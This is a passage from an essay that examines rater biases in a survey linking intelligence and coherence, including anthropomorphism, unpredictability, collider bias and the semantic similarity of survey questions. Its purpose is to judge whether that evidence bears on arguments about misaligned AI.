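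A variant of this holds that intelligent entities act in more kinds of environment, so raters see more varied behaviour and mistake it for inconsistency. This doesn't fit the facts very well. Amoebas live in more places than people do, and ants have spread much further than sloths. If varied surroundings lowered coherence scores, ants should score lower than sloths. Raters more plausibly respond to the range of things a creature can do in one place, or to how much of that range they know about. Some ants, for example, hold tournaments with neighbouring colonies, after which the winners enslave the losers, but few people who rank an ant have heard of this.

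Sohl-Dickstein's own alternative explanation is that people can't follow a clever creature's plans, which puts the fault with the observer. A jay that buries acorns in autumn seems to be throwing away food unless you see it dig them up in winter. If this is the main reason coherence ratings fall as intelligence rises, people who have studied jays should rank them as more coherent than other people do, and a novice's ranking should rise once someone explains the acorns. If jays really are wasting their abilities, an explanation should make much less difference, and might even lower the ranking by revealing how many acorns they never find.

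The survey's results for machine-learning models bear on this a little. Most of the raters worked with such models, so they should have understood them better than crows or sea anemones. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low coherence scores, the models should have scored comparatively well, but they were rated far less coherent than living creatures of the same rated intelligence. However, people who work with models also see them fail often and rarely see a sea anemone fail, which may have lowered the models' scores.

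## Known biases in seeing agency and coherence

Seeing a model fail every day could change how people rate it even if the model stays the same, and so could many other things. Psychologists have studied such influences for decades, usually by varying one detail, such as how fast a robot moves or how often a gadget misbehaves, and asking people what kind of mind they see. Such an effect is a bias only if the detail is irrelevant to the attribute being rated. A robot's speed is very weak evidence about whether it has intentions, but erratic behaviour may be a good reason to doubt that something has consistent goals.

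Almost all of these experiments measured attributed mind, agency or intelligence. Their bearing on judgments of coherence is mostly a matter of inference.

### Purpose in moving shapes

In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people an animation of moving shapes and asked them to describe it. Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, reports that all but one of the viewers described a human drama in which each shape had intentions, motives and feelings.

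Heider thought these motives helped people make sense of the film by giving it a unified structure. Without them, he wrote, it is "a chaos of juxtaposed items". Seeing purpose in behavior therefore probably makes it seem more coherent as well as more agentic. For example, once a viewer decides that the large triangle is a bully, nearly everything it does seems to fit that description.

The viewers had some basis for seeing intentions, though. Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) point out in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* that the shapes moved at a human pace and performed recognisable actions. There were real intentions behind the movement, but they were the filmmakers'.

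### Three causes of anthropomorphism

People anthropomorphise when they attribute humanlike characteristics, motives or emotions to something that isn't human, but they don't do this with everything they see. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three factors that determine when they do: how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and seems to apply, the motivation to explain and predict what the thing will do, and the desire for company.

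The knowledge factor predicts that people will give higher ratings to things that resemble humans. Urquiza Haas and Kotrschal (2015) summarise several studies in which people attributed more human mental states to an animal the more it looked and behaved like a person. We should therefore expect people to rate apes above ravens, and a chatbot above a chess program that plans further ahead.

Experiments support the role of prediction. In a study that Waytz describes, people watched videos of a robot, and those who could earn money by predicting its behaviour anthropomorphised it more than those who couldn't. In an older experiment with marbles that an electromagnet could move, participants who controlled the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, while those who didn't control it were significantly more likely to.

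The desire for company seems less important for ratings of agency. In the thesis *Artificial minds and real beliefs* (2025), Jacobs found that lonelier people attributed more feeling, but not more agency, to language models. The size of the effect on feeling depended on their earlier exposure to such models. Liking may have a broader effect, since *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind* cites evidence that people attribute more mind to those they like.

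### Unpredictable behaviour

A car that responds predictably seems mindless, but one that lurches forward while braking can seem to have a mind of its own. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (2010) gives this example and explains it by saying that mental states are useful for explaining things that act independently of us.

*Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies that tested the idea. In one, people whose computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more mind to them. The causation could run the other way, because someone who treats a computer as a person may remember more of its malfunctions. But in three other studies, participants evaluated predictable and unpredictable gadgets or robots, and each time attributed more mental states to the unpredictable ones. Evaluating the unpredictable ones also produced more activity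 in brain regions that people use to think about minds. The remaining study was the one in which people were paid to predict a robot's behavior.

Epley and colleagues had found the same in 2008, when people who watched a video of two dogs rated the one that moved less predictably as more humanlike. Bad outcomes can have a similar effect. When people played money games against an unknown opponent, those who lost or got an unfair share were more likely to infer that the opponent had intentions and wasn't just a computer.

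Unpredictability should have the opposite effect on judgments of coherence. Suppose one robot vacuum cleaner cleans the kitchen in straight rows every morning, while another sometimes cleans and sometimes circles a table leg for an hour. Given these findings, people should see more of a mind in the second. But they would surely rate it as less coherent if asked how well a single fixed utility function explained each machine's behaviour, or which machine was more of a "hot mess".

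If entities on a list differ in how predictable they seem, this alone could make attributed mind and judged coherence move in opposite directions. It could also have contributed to the downward slopes in the 2023 survey, if an impression of mind affects rankings of intelligence. People's ratings of thought and planning are almost inseparable, which is some reason to think it does, but a computer that keeps crashing seems wilful without seeming clever. Sohl-Dickstein told his raters to ignore competence, which removed an obvious reason to rank erratic entities low for intelligence, but nobody knows whether any rater ranked them higher as a result.

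Researchers could easily test whether people's responses to surprise explain part of the relationship Sohl-Dickstein found between ratings of intelligence and coherence. They could show one group a predictable robot and another group an unpredictable version of it, then use his wording to ask half of each group about the robot's intelligence and the other half about its coherence. If unpredictability raised the intelligence ratings and lowered the coherence ratings, responses to surprise would probably explain part of the relationship. If it lowered both, this explanation would fail.

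Attributing intentions to something can make its behaviour look more regular, though this effect may shrink as people think about what they have seen. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people expect its trends to continue. In another experiment, Waytz and colleagues showed people short films of animated shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a robot. Participants wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterwards they felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described as human, though it isn't clear that they could actually predict them better.

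Someone who has just watched the second vacuum cleaner might call it a mess, but an hour later they might explain that it hates the kitchen and likes the bathroom. Because that would be a consistent preference, their coherence rating should rise again. Surprise may therefore lower judged coherence less when raters have had more time to invent a motive.

### Reading accidents as intentions

Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people initially take all behaviour to be intentional and have to override that interpretation to see an accident. Participants read sentences such as "He set the house on fire" and decided whether the action was more likely deliberate or accidental. Those who had to answer quickly judged significantly more actions to be deliberate.

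Rosset then asked people to describe the actions in their own words, so that nothing in the task reminded them that an accident was possible. They interpreted even more of the actions as intentional, including typical accidents such as breaking a vase. In a third study, some people sorted 12 sentences into intentional and unintentional actions, while others sorted them into pleasant and unpleasant ones. The first group later remembered more of the unintentional actions than the second group did. Rosset takes this as a sign that recognising an accident takes extra mental work.

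The evidence is mixed. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found that time pressure made no difference. Their participants also responded faster and more consistently to unintentional actions, the reverse of what we would expect if people had to correct a first impression to recognise an accident.

Brotherton and French (2015), in *Intention Seekers*, reused the 12 most ambiguous of Rosset's 34 sentences. The 86 students interpreted an average of 7.47 as intentional, significantly more than half. But an unbiased reader wouldn't necessarily interpret half of them as intentional. One of the sentences was "She kicked the dog", and perhaps most people who kick dogs do it on purpose. Some answers are also hard to interpret. One student pictured a man outside a burning house with a petrol can, laughing maniacally, and still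 classified the fire as an accident.

If people are biased toward seeing actions as deliberate, the bias raises their ratings of agency, but it could raise or lower their ratings of coherence. Suppose a company dismisses its engineers in March and hires new ones in May. A rater who sees both decisions as parts of a plan to cut wages will find the company coherent, while one who thinks both were deliberate but can't see a plan will call it self-undermining. A rater who learns that the dismissals were a payroll error may disregard them when judging coherence.

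Sohl-Dickstein asked his raters not to overthink the rankings, which resembles Rosset's time pressure. Given the failed replication, it would be unwise to assume that hurrying made the raters see more intention.

### Speed

Morewedge and colleagues found that people attribute less mind to things whose speed is further from a human's. They asked 240 people to rate familiar targets, such as wolves, sloths, vines and rocks, for speed and for how clearly they appear to have a mind. The average correlations between mind ratings and distance from human speed were −0.50, −0.44 and −0.63 in three samples. Among the animals, brain weight didn't predict the mind ratings. People rated a Venus flytrap as faster than a sunflower, and on a scale that ran to 115, they gave the flytrap 32 for mind and the sunflower 11.

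Three experiments then varied speed directly:

- In one, 63 students watched films of robots, animated shapes and action figures, including a plastic Godzilla, at slow, medium or fast speed. They rated how conscious, intentional, thoughtful and intelligent each target seemed. Medium speed, which matched human movement, got the highest ratings.
- In another, 49 students watched people walk down a city street at about half the normal pace, the normal pace, or one and a half times the normal pace. The students thought that the people who walked at normal pace were more intelligent and competent than the others.
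- In the last, 94 students watched a purple blob eat a stop sign, a car and a bicycle. The blob always moved at the same speed, but the people in the background moved faster, slower or at the blob's pace. Students attributed most mind to the blob when its speed matched theirs, though the effect was small.

Another interpretation is that people simply prefer a normal pace. *Timescale Halo* (Hernandez, Preston and Hepler, 2014) found that people attributed more good qualities and fewer bad ones to walkers who moved at average speed, and suggested that the original effect may reflect general approval rather than anything specific to mind. If so, a human pace should also raise judged coherence, at least when the question contains an insult like "hot mess".

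The entities in the 2023 survey act on very different timescales. An oak tree responds to its surroundings over years, Congress can spend months on one bill, and an image classifier labels a photograph in a fraction of a second. If the speed effect carries over to names on a list, which the students' films don't show, it would lower the rated intelligence of all three. The ratings of wolves and sloths are closer to the survey because those participants also judged from memory, but people may think sloths are dim for reasons other than their speed.

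### The unity of groups

People can't judge a company's mind by its face or walking speed, so their judgment may depend on how much they see the company as a single unit, a quality psychologists call entitativity. In *The Group-Member Mind Trade-Off* (2012), Adam Waytz and Liane Young found that when people attributed more of a collective mind to a group, they also saw it as more cohesive and attributed less mind to its individual members. *Lost in the crowd* (2013) found that people saw less mind in someone who seemed part of a cohesive group than in someone who stood apart from it. Seeing a company as cohesive can therefore lead people to attribute more mind to the company and less to its employees.

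Looking unified almost certainly makes a group seem more coherent, because it also makes the group seem to have one set of goals. That inference is sometimes fair, but how unified a group looks also depends on how much outsiders can see. Members of Congress disagree in public as part of their job, while a company's directors can argue just as bitterly in private and then issue a single press release. Congress may be near the bottom of the coherence ranking partly because its disagreements are public.

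The same tendency goes much further in conspiracy theories. According to Brotherton and French, conspirators in these theories are extraordinarily good at planning and controlling events, and little is left to chance or unintended consequences. Among 83 students, belief in conspiracies correlated at 0.39 with a tendency to anthropomorphise animals and objects. People evidently differ in how readily they see intention, so two raters who had read the same news could give the same government quite different coherence ratings.

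### Brief exposure to language models

A short video about AI can change how much of a mind people think it has. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues assigned 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI to four groups. Three groups each watched a video of less than five minutes that presented language models as machines that predict the next word, as tools for everyday tasks, or as companions that might connect with people. The fourth group watched no video. All participants then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired.

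People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.40 for everyone else. The machine and tool videos made no detectable difference to these ratings. People who had watched any of the videos were more confident in their answers than people who hadn't, but their answers were no different on average, so a rater's confidence is a poor guide to how much they have learned.

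Nine months later, Chen and colleagues replicated the effect of the companion video with 604 new participants. This time participants also answered factual questions with help from Theta, a fictitious model that was sometimes wrong or inconsistent. The videos didn't affect how much people relied on Theta overall. When its answers were inconsistent, however, people who had watched the machine video relied on it less than the others did. They may have taken the inconsistency more seriously because they had just learned how such a model produces text. If so, framing also affects judgments of coherence, and here it probably improved them.

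Different descriptions of an AI can also affect different ratings. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, ran four experiments with 2,702 people, in which a short text described an AI as autonomous, sentient, both or neither. Calling the AI sentient led people to attribute more mind to it than calling it autonomous did, while calling it autonomous did more to make AI seem threatening. Calling it sentient also raised its perceived autonomy more than calling it autonomous raised its perceived sentience. Survey wording that suggests an AI has feelings could therefore raise ratings of its autonomy without giving any evidence that it is autonomous.

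Exposure to language models may also change the standard people compare them against. Jacobs found that after encountering language models, people rated their own agency and experience more highly but were less inclined to think of these as uniquely human. A machine could therefore fall in a ranking that includes humans because the rater's opinion of humans has risen.

Many chatbots now display a summary of their "reasoning" before they answer, or status labels such as "planning" and "evaluating". In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that such displays encourage people to see the model as a thinking agent. They report no experiment of their own, but they cite studies in which the displayed steps did not accurately represent how the model reached its answer. An orderly plan on the screen could make a model seem more coherent than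 it is. It could also be good evidence of coherence if the model then carries out the plan, so raters should pay more attention to what the model does next.

### Generalising from one success or failure

Nobody can test a language model on every task, so people see it do a few things and guess about the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied these guesses in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks.

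For most pairs of questions that Vafa and colleagues drew at random, people didn't revise their estimate. For example, learning that a model knew about a television sitcom had little effect on whether people expected it to do arithmetic. Mistakes influenced people more than successes. A small language model that the researchers trained to predict the revisions gave an average chance of revision of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

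They then used this model to predict people's expectations and compared those with the performance of eight AI systems. When misplaced trust and misplaced distrust counted equally, GPT-4, the most capable system, matched expectations best. But if someone should use a system only when they are at least 99% sure of a correct answer, misplaced trust has to count 99 times as much as misplaced distrust. By that standard GPT-4 came last, though only slightly, scoring 0.379 against 0.392 for the best system. Because it answered more questions correctly than the weaker systems, people expected too much of it on the questions it got wrong.

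These systems are long out of date, but newer ones still perform unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their performance "jagged" and notes that systems that excel at complex tasks can still invent citations and become much less accurate when a maths problem includes irrelevant information.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) suggest in *Human Learning about AI* that people misjudge AI because they expect it to find the same things difficult as humans do. On 414 maths problems from an international school test, an early version of ChatGPT got 82% right and the average person 67%, but whether ChatGPT solved a problem was unrelated to how hard people found it. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that are hard for people, though this tendency was about half as strong as when they predicted another human's answers. They also lowered their expectations most after ChatGPT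 failed an easy problem and raised them most after it solved a hard one.

People can sensibly infer how well a person will do on one task from how well they do on another. For example, an adult who can't add 7 and 5 probably can't do calculus. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people make such predictions well for humans but poorly for language models. It also finds that people project themselves onto AI, predicting that a model would make choices similar to their own.

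Presenting an AI as humanlike can lead people to make worse decisions about when to use it. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants assign 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and see whether the one they chose solved it. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. If half the problems are easy, giving them all to the AI solves 66%, while giving the easy ones to humans and the hard ones to the AI solves 72%. After all 60 problems, 34% of participants still chose the AI for everything if it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% if it was presented as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

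The same habit can make people reject a useful system. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot called Dewey, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real answers that were equally useless. Some were mistakes a person might make, such as answering a question about which car seat to buy with advice about where to install it. Others were stranger, such as answering the same question by recommending baby food. The strange answers reduced people's belief in the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones, although most of Dewey's answers to other questions were highly useful.

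People also expect AI abilities to be more uniform than they are. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants overestimated AI agents relative to themselves, and expected an agent's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence against this. Vafa and colleagues found that people generalised little between most pairs of questions. These results don't necessarily conflict, since Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in maths as closely related to ability in physics but only loosely related to ability in literature.

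Because of these habits, a rating of intelligence may depend on which success or failure the rater remembers. A researcher who thinks of a model's best proof will rate it much higher than one who remembers it miscounting the letters in a word. In ratings of coherence, uneven ability can also look like conflicting goals. A system that drafts an excellent contract and then miscounts the chairs in a photograph is unreliable, but it isn't pursuing conflicting goals. A rater who has the phrase "hot mess" in mind may still give it a lower coherence score.

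### Why no single correction works

Subtracting a fixed amount from every agency rating to correct for anthropomorphism would make some ratings more accurate and others less. It would help when raters know a model from an advertisement for AI companions, but not when they have just seen a capable model fail at simple arithmetic and already rate it too low. Even the right correction for agency would not be enough, because the same unpredictable behaviour that leads people to attribute too much mind to a model could also lead them to underrate its coherence.

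The effects are also hard to add up. Chen and colleagues measured a difference on a seven-point scale, Rosset counted sentences, and Morewedge and colleagues asked people to mark a line. None of these measures can be converted into places in a ranking of 60 entities. The table therefore gives only the likely direction of each effect, and most of the entries for coherence are inferences.

| Influence on the rater | Rated intelligence | Rated agency or mind | Judged coherence |
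|---|---|---|---|
| Movement that looks purposeful | Unclear | Up | Up |
| Resemblance to humans | Probably up | Up | Unclear |
| Unpredictable behaviour | Unclear | Up | Down, until the rater finds a motive |
| Reading accidents as intentions (disputed) | Unclear | Up | Up if the acts seem to fit a plan, down if they clash |
| Movement at a human pace | Up | Up | Probably up, through general approval |
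| Apparent unity of a group | Unclear | Up for the group, down for its members | Up |
| Presentation of AI as a companion | Probably up | Up | Unclear |
| An AI failure on a task people find easy | Down | Probably down | Probably down |
| An AI success on a task people find hard | Up | Probably up | Unclear |

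## When a correlation between ratings shows a correlation between traits

A bias doesn't change a correlation if it affects every entity equally. If raters scored ants, companies and image classifiers all ten points too high for coherence, the differences between their scores would stay the same, and so would the correlation between coherence and intelligence. A bias distorts that correlation when it affects more intelligent entities differently from less intelligent ones.

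Leising, Borgstede and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?*, distinguish between a rating, the judgment behind it, and what they call substance. The rating is what someone writes down, and it contains some random noise. Substance means the real differences between people that would exist even if nobody judged anyone. For example, how often Tom smiles is substance, while Paula's impression that Tom is joyful is a judgment.

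Entities rated smarter were also rated less coherent. To conclude that smarter entities are less coherent, we have to assume that the rankings reflect what the raters thought, that the raters were right about how the entities behave, and that the entities on the list resemble the ones left off it.

### Random disagreement and shared mistakes

Sohl-Dickstein's coherence raters disagreed widely, but if their disagreement was random, it probably didn't produce the downward slopes.

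Suppose that the rankings of any two coherence raters correlate at 0.2. (This number and the others in this example are invented.) We can then treat each ranking as a mixture of a view that all the raters share, which makes up 20% of the variation, and personal quirks, which make up the other 80%. Averaging six rankings leaves the shared 20 alone but divides the variation from quirks by six, from 80 to about 13. The shared view is now 20 parts out of 33, or 60%. Psychologists call this proportion the reliability of the average. The Spearman–Brown formula gives it for any number of raters *k* whose rankings correlate at *r*:

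reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = (6 × 0.2) / (1 + 5 × 0.2) = 0.6

If the five intelligence raters agree better, at 0.6, their average has a reliability of 0.88. The expected correlation between the two averages is then the correlation between the two shared views multiplied by the square root of 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.73. If the shared views correlate at −0.7, the averages will correlate at about −0.51. If the shared views are unrelated, the expected correlation is still zero. Random disagreement therefore flattens a slope, so Sohl-Dickstein's plots may understate how strongly his raters' shared views were related.

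Noise can still produce a slope when the list is short. With 15 entities, two unrelated rankings will have a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative, about 6% of the time. But noise is equally likely to produce upward and downward slopes, so all three of Sohl-Dickstein's slopes would point down by chance only one time in eight, and all three would be steep as well much less often.

A mistake that the raters share is more dangerous. Suppose intelligence and coherence are unrelated, but every coherence rater gives equal weight to how coherent an entity is and to how simple its behaviour looks. Suppose also that this apparent simplicity is unrelated to real coherence and correlates with intelligence at −0.8. The raters' shared view of coherence will then correlate with intelligence at −0.8 divided by the square root of 2, or −0.57, although the true correlation is zero. Random disagreement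 will weaken the correlation in the plot to about −0.41.

Recruiting more raters would make this worse. With 100 coherence raters, the plot would show a correlation of about −0.52, because averaging removes individual raters' quirks but not the mistake they share. The error bars would also shrink, so the false result would look more reliable.

### The choice of entities

Sohl-Dickstein's error bars show how much the slope might change with different raters, but not how much it might change if other people had written the lists.

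In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer describe a similar gap in psychology, using one of their own experiments. People imagined walking into a room just as a man rolled three dice. They guessed that he had been rolling for longer if the dice showed three sixes than if they showed two sixes and a three. A large replication project repeated the experiment 36 times and got a significant result in 30. Monin and Oppenheimer pointed out that every laboratory had used the same rolls in the same story. They put more trust in another of their studies, which a single laboratory had run with 16 different situations. The effect held overall, though its strength varied and it didn't appear in a few of the situations.

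Sixty entities are much better than one story about dice, but the slope within each category is estimated from far fewer. Suppose someone ranks 15 companies and finds a correlation of −0.6 between intelligence and coherence. Even if the 15 are a random sample, the correlation among companies in general could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.85 to −0.13. A thousand raters would not narrow that range, because it comes from having only 15 companies.

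The usual remedy is a statistical model that treats both the raters and the entities as samples from larger populations. Monin and Oppenheimer warn that four items are too few for this, and mention 30 as an example of a large set. The model also requires something like a random sample of entities, but in 2023 a single scientist wrote each list. Another scientist asked to list institutions might have named monasteries and orchestras instead of Congress, and nobody knows how that would have affected the slope.

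### Fame as a filter

A list that people write from memory contains only things they have heard of, which can create a correlation between traits even if every rater judges them perfectly. Suppose that half of 100 organisations are intelligent and half are coherent, and that the two traits are independent, so each of the four combinations describes 25 organisations. Suppose also that either trait is enough to make an organisation well known.

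| | Coherent | Not coherent |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 25, all well known | 25, all well known |
| Not intelligent | 25, all well known | 25, none well known |

Anyone listing famous organisations will draw from the 75 in the three well-known groups. Among these, half of the intelligent organisations are coherent, but all of the unintelligent ones are, because they needed coherence to become famous. The correlation between intelligence and coherence is zero among all 100 organisations and −0.5 among the 75.

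Statisticians call this collider bias. It is weaker when fame depends less strictly on the two traits. If five of the organisations with neither trait also become famous, perhaps through a scandal, the correlation weakens from −0.5 to −0.33.

Sohl-Dickstein asked for "well known" machine learning models and well-known people, so this filter could have affected both lists. He asked for "diverse" institutions, but his colleague could still name only those he or she had heard of. The filter seems less likely to have affected the list of organisms. People know about oak trees because oaks are large and common, and would probably know about them however muddled their behavior was.

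Selection can also weaken a correlation. The list of people included hardly anyone below median intelligence. If intelligence and coherence correlated at −0.5 in the whole population and both followed bell curves, the correlation among the more intelligent half would be only about −0.33. So a weak correlation among the famous people is compatible with a stronger one among people in general.

A correlation that comes from selection is real among the things selected, so it can be true that famous organisations tend to be either clever or coherent. But the correlation doesn't support predictions about change. In the invented example, making a famous organisation more intelligent would not change its coherence. The argument about misaligned AI is about what happens to a system's goals as developers make it more capable, so following the same company or model family as it improves would be a better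 test.

Researchers could remove the filter from the list of companies by drawing companies at random from an official register. But most raters would know nothing about most of these companies and would need descriptions. Whoever wrote the descriptions would decide which successes and blunders the raters saw, which would reintroduce the filter.

### Similarity of meaning

In 1965 the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade warned that scientists find it easy "to confuse propositions about the world with propositions about language". In *Roy G. D'Andrade*, Shweder (2020) recalls that the two of them developed this warning into what was later known as the systematic distortion hypothesis. They held that when people rate others from memory, they confuse which descriptions are alike in meaning with which behaviours occur together. Raters who remember someone as talkative will also call that person adventurous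 and sociable, because those words belong to the stereotype of an extravert, even if the person is talkative at dinner and otherwise a recluse.

Shweder gives an example from research on dependency in children. Classroom observers found that the children who asked their teacher for help were not typically the ones who sought attention or physical closeness. Yet when people filled in rating forms from memory, psychologists usually found strong correlations between such behaviours.

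To test the idea, Shweder and D'Andrade reviewed seven studies in which observers had counted people's behaviour as it happened and later rated the same people from memory. For each pair of behaviours, they compared how strongly the counts correlated, how strongly the ratings correlated, and how similar the two descriptions were in meaning. Romer and Revelle (1984) report in *Personality Traits* that, on average, the pattern of ratings correlated at 0.75 with the pattern of meanings but at only about 0.25 with the pattern of counted behaviour.

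Theodore Newcomb's 1931 study of 30 boys at a summer camp shows how far a correlation between ratings can exceed the correlation between the behaviours themselves. In the daily records, loud expressions of delight or disapproval correlated at only 0.08 with talking a lot at the table. In the ratings that observers gave afterwards, the same two behaviours correlated at 0.92.

Critics objected to the counts more than to the ratings. Jack Block and colleagues argued in 1979 that a mismatch could arise for many reasons, including how the researchers defined each behaviour. Romer and Revelle pointed out that observers usually record each action only under the category that fits it best. If a boy takes charge of a game, the observer marks "dominant" and leaves "extraverted" at zero, although the act was both. When two categories overlap in meaning, recording an action under one keeps it out of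 the other, so their counts correlate weakly or even negatively however the boys behave.

Romer and Revelle showed this with eight psychology graduate students, who read 32 sentences about eight imaginary men, such as one saying that Rick was self-confident at the meeting. Four students chose which of eight traits best described each sentence, while the other four rated each sentence on all eight. Afterwards, all the students rated the men from memory. The students who had chosen a single trait showed the usual distortion. The traits' similarity in meaning correlated 0.67 with the pattern of correlations in their ratings from memory, but only 0.40 with the pattern in their original records. For the students who had used all eight traits, the link with meaning was no stronger in the ratings from memory (0.63) than in the original records (0.71).

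This result is good evidence that a recording method can produce the same pattern as distorted memory. It is weaker evidence about people, because Romer and Revelle built each imaginary man to show one trait consistently and described him in words chosen from that trait. It also doesn't show that correlated ratings reflect independent behaviours. If one act counts as both dominant and extraverted, the two ratings will correlate partly because they describe the same act.

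Semin and Greenslade's *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* argues that similarity of meaning organises people's use of trait adjectives but not their use of verbs for specific behaviour. If so, ratings of "intelligent" and "coherent" could correlate because the words have similar meanings, even if the traits are unrelated. Ratings of behaviour like "starts a project and then cancels it" should be less vulnerable, but such descriptions are harder to apply to subjects such as an oak tree.

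The Japanese adults in the study by Takahashi and colleagues tended to give high ratings for "rational" to whatever they rated as "intelligent". If the raters in Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 survey had merely followed such associations between words, they would have ranked the more intelligent entities as more coherent. They did the opposite, which counts in the survey's favour. But his coherence question also contained the words "single" and "fixed", which suggest simplicity, and simplicity is nearly the opposite of what people mean by intelligence. Associations between words may therefore still explain the result.

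### Predicting survey results from text alone

Software can now estimate how much of a survey's outcome follows from its wording. In *Predicting Survey Responses*, Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014) used programs to score how similar in meaning each pair of questions was in several workplace surveys. One of their examples is the pair "I like to work here" and "I do not want to quit this job". Anyone who agrees with the first will probably agree with the second, whatever the job is like.

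When 1,649 people at a financial company rated their immediate supervisors, the similarity in meaning between questions alone accounted for 79% of the variation in the correlations among 990 pairs of questions. In two other workplaces it accounted for 53% and 47%. Some of the correlations were between leadership and its supposed effects, such as effort at work. If a program can predict such a correlation from the wording of the questions before anyone has answered them, finding it in the answers is weak evidence that good leadership makes people work harder.

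The programs needed help only with the direction of correlations. They scored "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar, so Arnulf and colleagues used leadership theory to decide in advance which pairs of questions should correlate negatively. Much newer models have the same weakness. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, found that a standard model rated "I am the life of the party" about as similar to "I make friends easily" as to "I keep in the background". Raw similarity scores therefore can't predict that the main correlation in the 2023 survey is negative.

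Arnulf and colleagues also found a kind of survey that their programs couldn't predict. On a personality test taken by 5,332 business students, similarity of meaning accounted for 0.4% of the variation. They had expected a poor result, because people who write such tests deliberately ask about varied behaviour and avoid paraphrases. Later software has done better on tests of this type. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared the wording of a 50-question personality test with the answers of 874,434 people and found a correlation of 0.46 between how similar two questions were and how similarly people answered them.

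Hommel and Arslan trained a model on correlations from real surveys. In a preregistered test on questions the model had not seen, its predictions correlated at 0.59 with the actual correlations between single questions and at 0.84 with those between whole scales. In an earlier attempt, the predictions of a general-purpose model without this training correlated at 0.22 for single questions.

Survey correlations can still reflect facts about people as well as the meanings of words. A program that has read enough could predict that tall people have big feet, which is a fact about human bodies. Hommel and Arslan's model improved partly because they taught it about contradiction and partly because it learned which answers tend to go together in real people. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) similarly concludes that language models capture some of the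 deeper structure of people's beliefs. A correct prediction from text may come from the meaning of the questions or from knowledge of the world, and we can't tell which from the model's accuracy alone.

Correlations between people's answers are more informative when the wording of the questions doesn't predict them. Yanitski and Westbury describe a Japanese study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints went together in people's answers but not in the language of the questions. The most likely explanation is that people tend to have these symptoms together.

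Researchers could look for something similar with the two questions from 2023 by showing them to people without any list of entities and asking whether more intelligent things will tend to score higher or lower on coherence. If most people said "higher", the downward slopes would be surprising, and better evidence that the raters had drawn on what they knew about particular entities. If most said "lower", the slopes might reflect either a general idea the raters brought with them or a fact everybody already knew.

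### What separate groups of raters can remove

Sohl-Dickstein's survey used separate groups of raters, which protects it against the halo effect, in which one person's liking for something influences every rating they give it. Leising and colleagues list five sources of correlation between ratings. One of them is liking, which we need to split in two to see what the survey's design achieves.

| Source of the correlation | Example | Would separate groups of raters remove it? |
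|---|---|---|
| A common cause | A head injury causes headaches and dizziness | No, and they shouldn't |
| One trait causes the other | Someone who gets into fights loses jobs | No, and they shouldn't |
| The same clue informs both ratings | Arriving late makes a man seem both unpunctual and unreliable | No |
| One rater's liking | Peter likes Tina, so he calls her joyful and not jealous | Yes |
| Liking that most raters share | A symmetrical face makes a woman seem attractive and intelligent | No |
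| Habits in using the scale | Peter agrees with almost any statement | Yes |

Sorting a list controls for raters' habits in using the scale, even without separate groups. A rater who sorts 60 entities has to use each position from 1 to 60 exactly once, so nobody can place everything near the top.

Shared likes and dislikes still affect the ratings because the separate groups come from the same society. If only one rater despises Congress, that affects only one ranking, but if all eleven do, both averages will be too low. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that everyone shares, just as it doesn't remove a shared mistake about simplicity.

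Liking can't explain the downward slopes, however. Calling something intelligent is a compliment, and so is saying that it isn't a hot mess, so a halo effect would have led raters to rank the same entities high for both intelligence and coherence. If there was a halo effect, the real relationship in the raters' minds was steeper than the plots show.

Stereotypes that combine a compliment with an insult are a better explanation. People in many countries grow up with stories about industrious ants and absent-minded professors. Someone who has never watched an ant can rank it low on intelligence because insects are said to be simple, and another person who has never watched one can rank it high on coherence because ants are said to be hard-working. Even if the two raters have never met, their rankings will still be negatively correlated, and the correlation will be evidence about ants only to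 the extent that the stories are accurate.

The two groups of raters could produce the same effect without any stereotype if they relied on the same clue. For example, one group may treat complicated behaviour as a sign of intelligence while the other treats it as a sign of inconsistency. Both axes of the plot would then show how complicated each entity looks, with one axis reversed.

### How far the ranking should move an estimate

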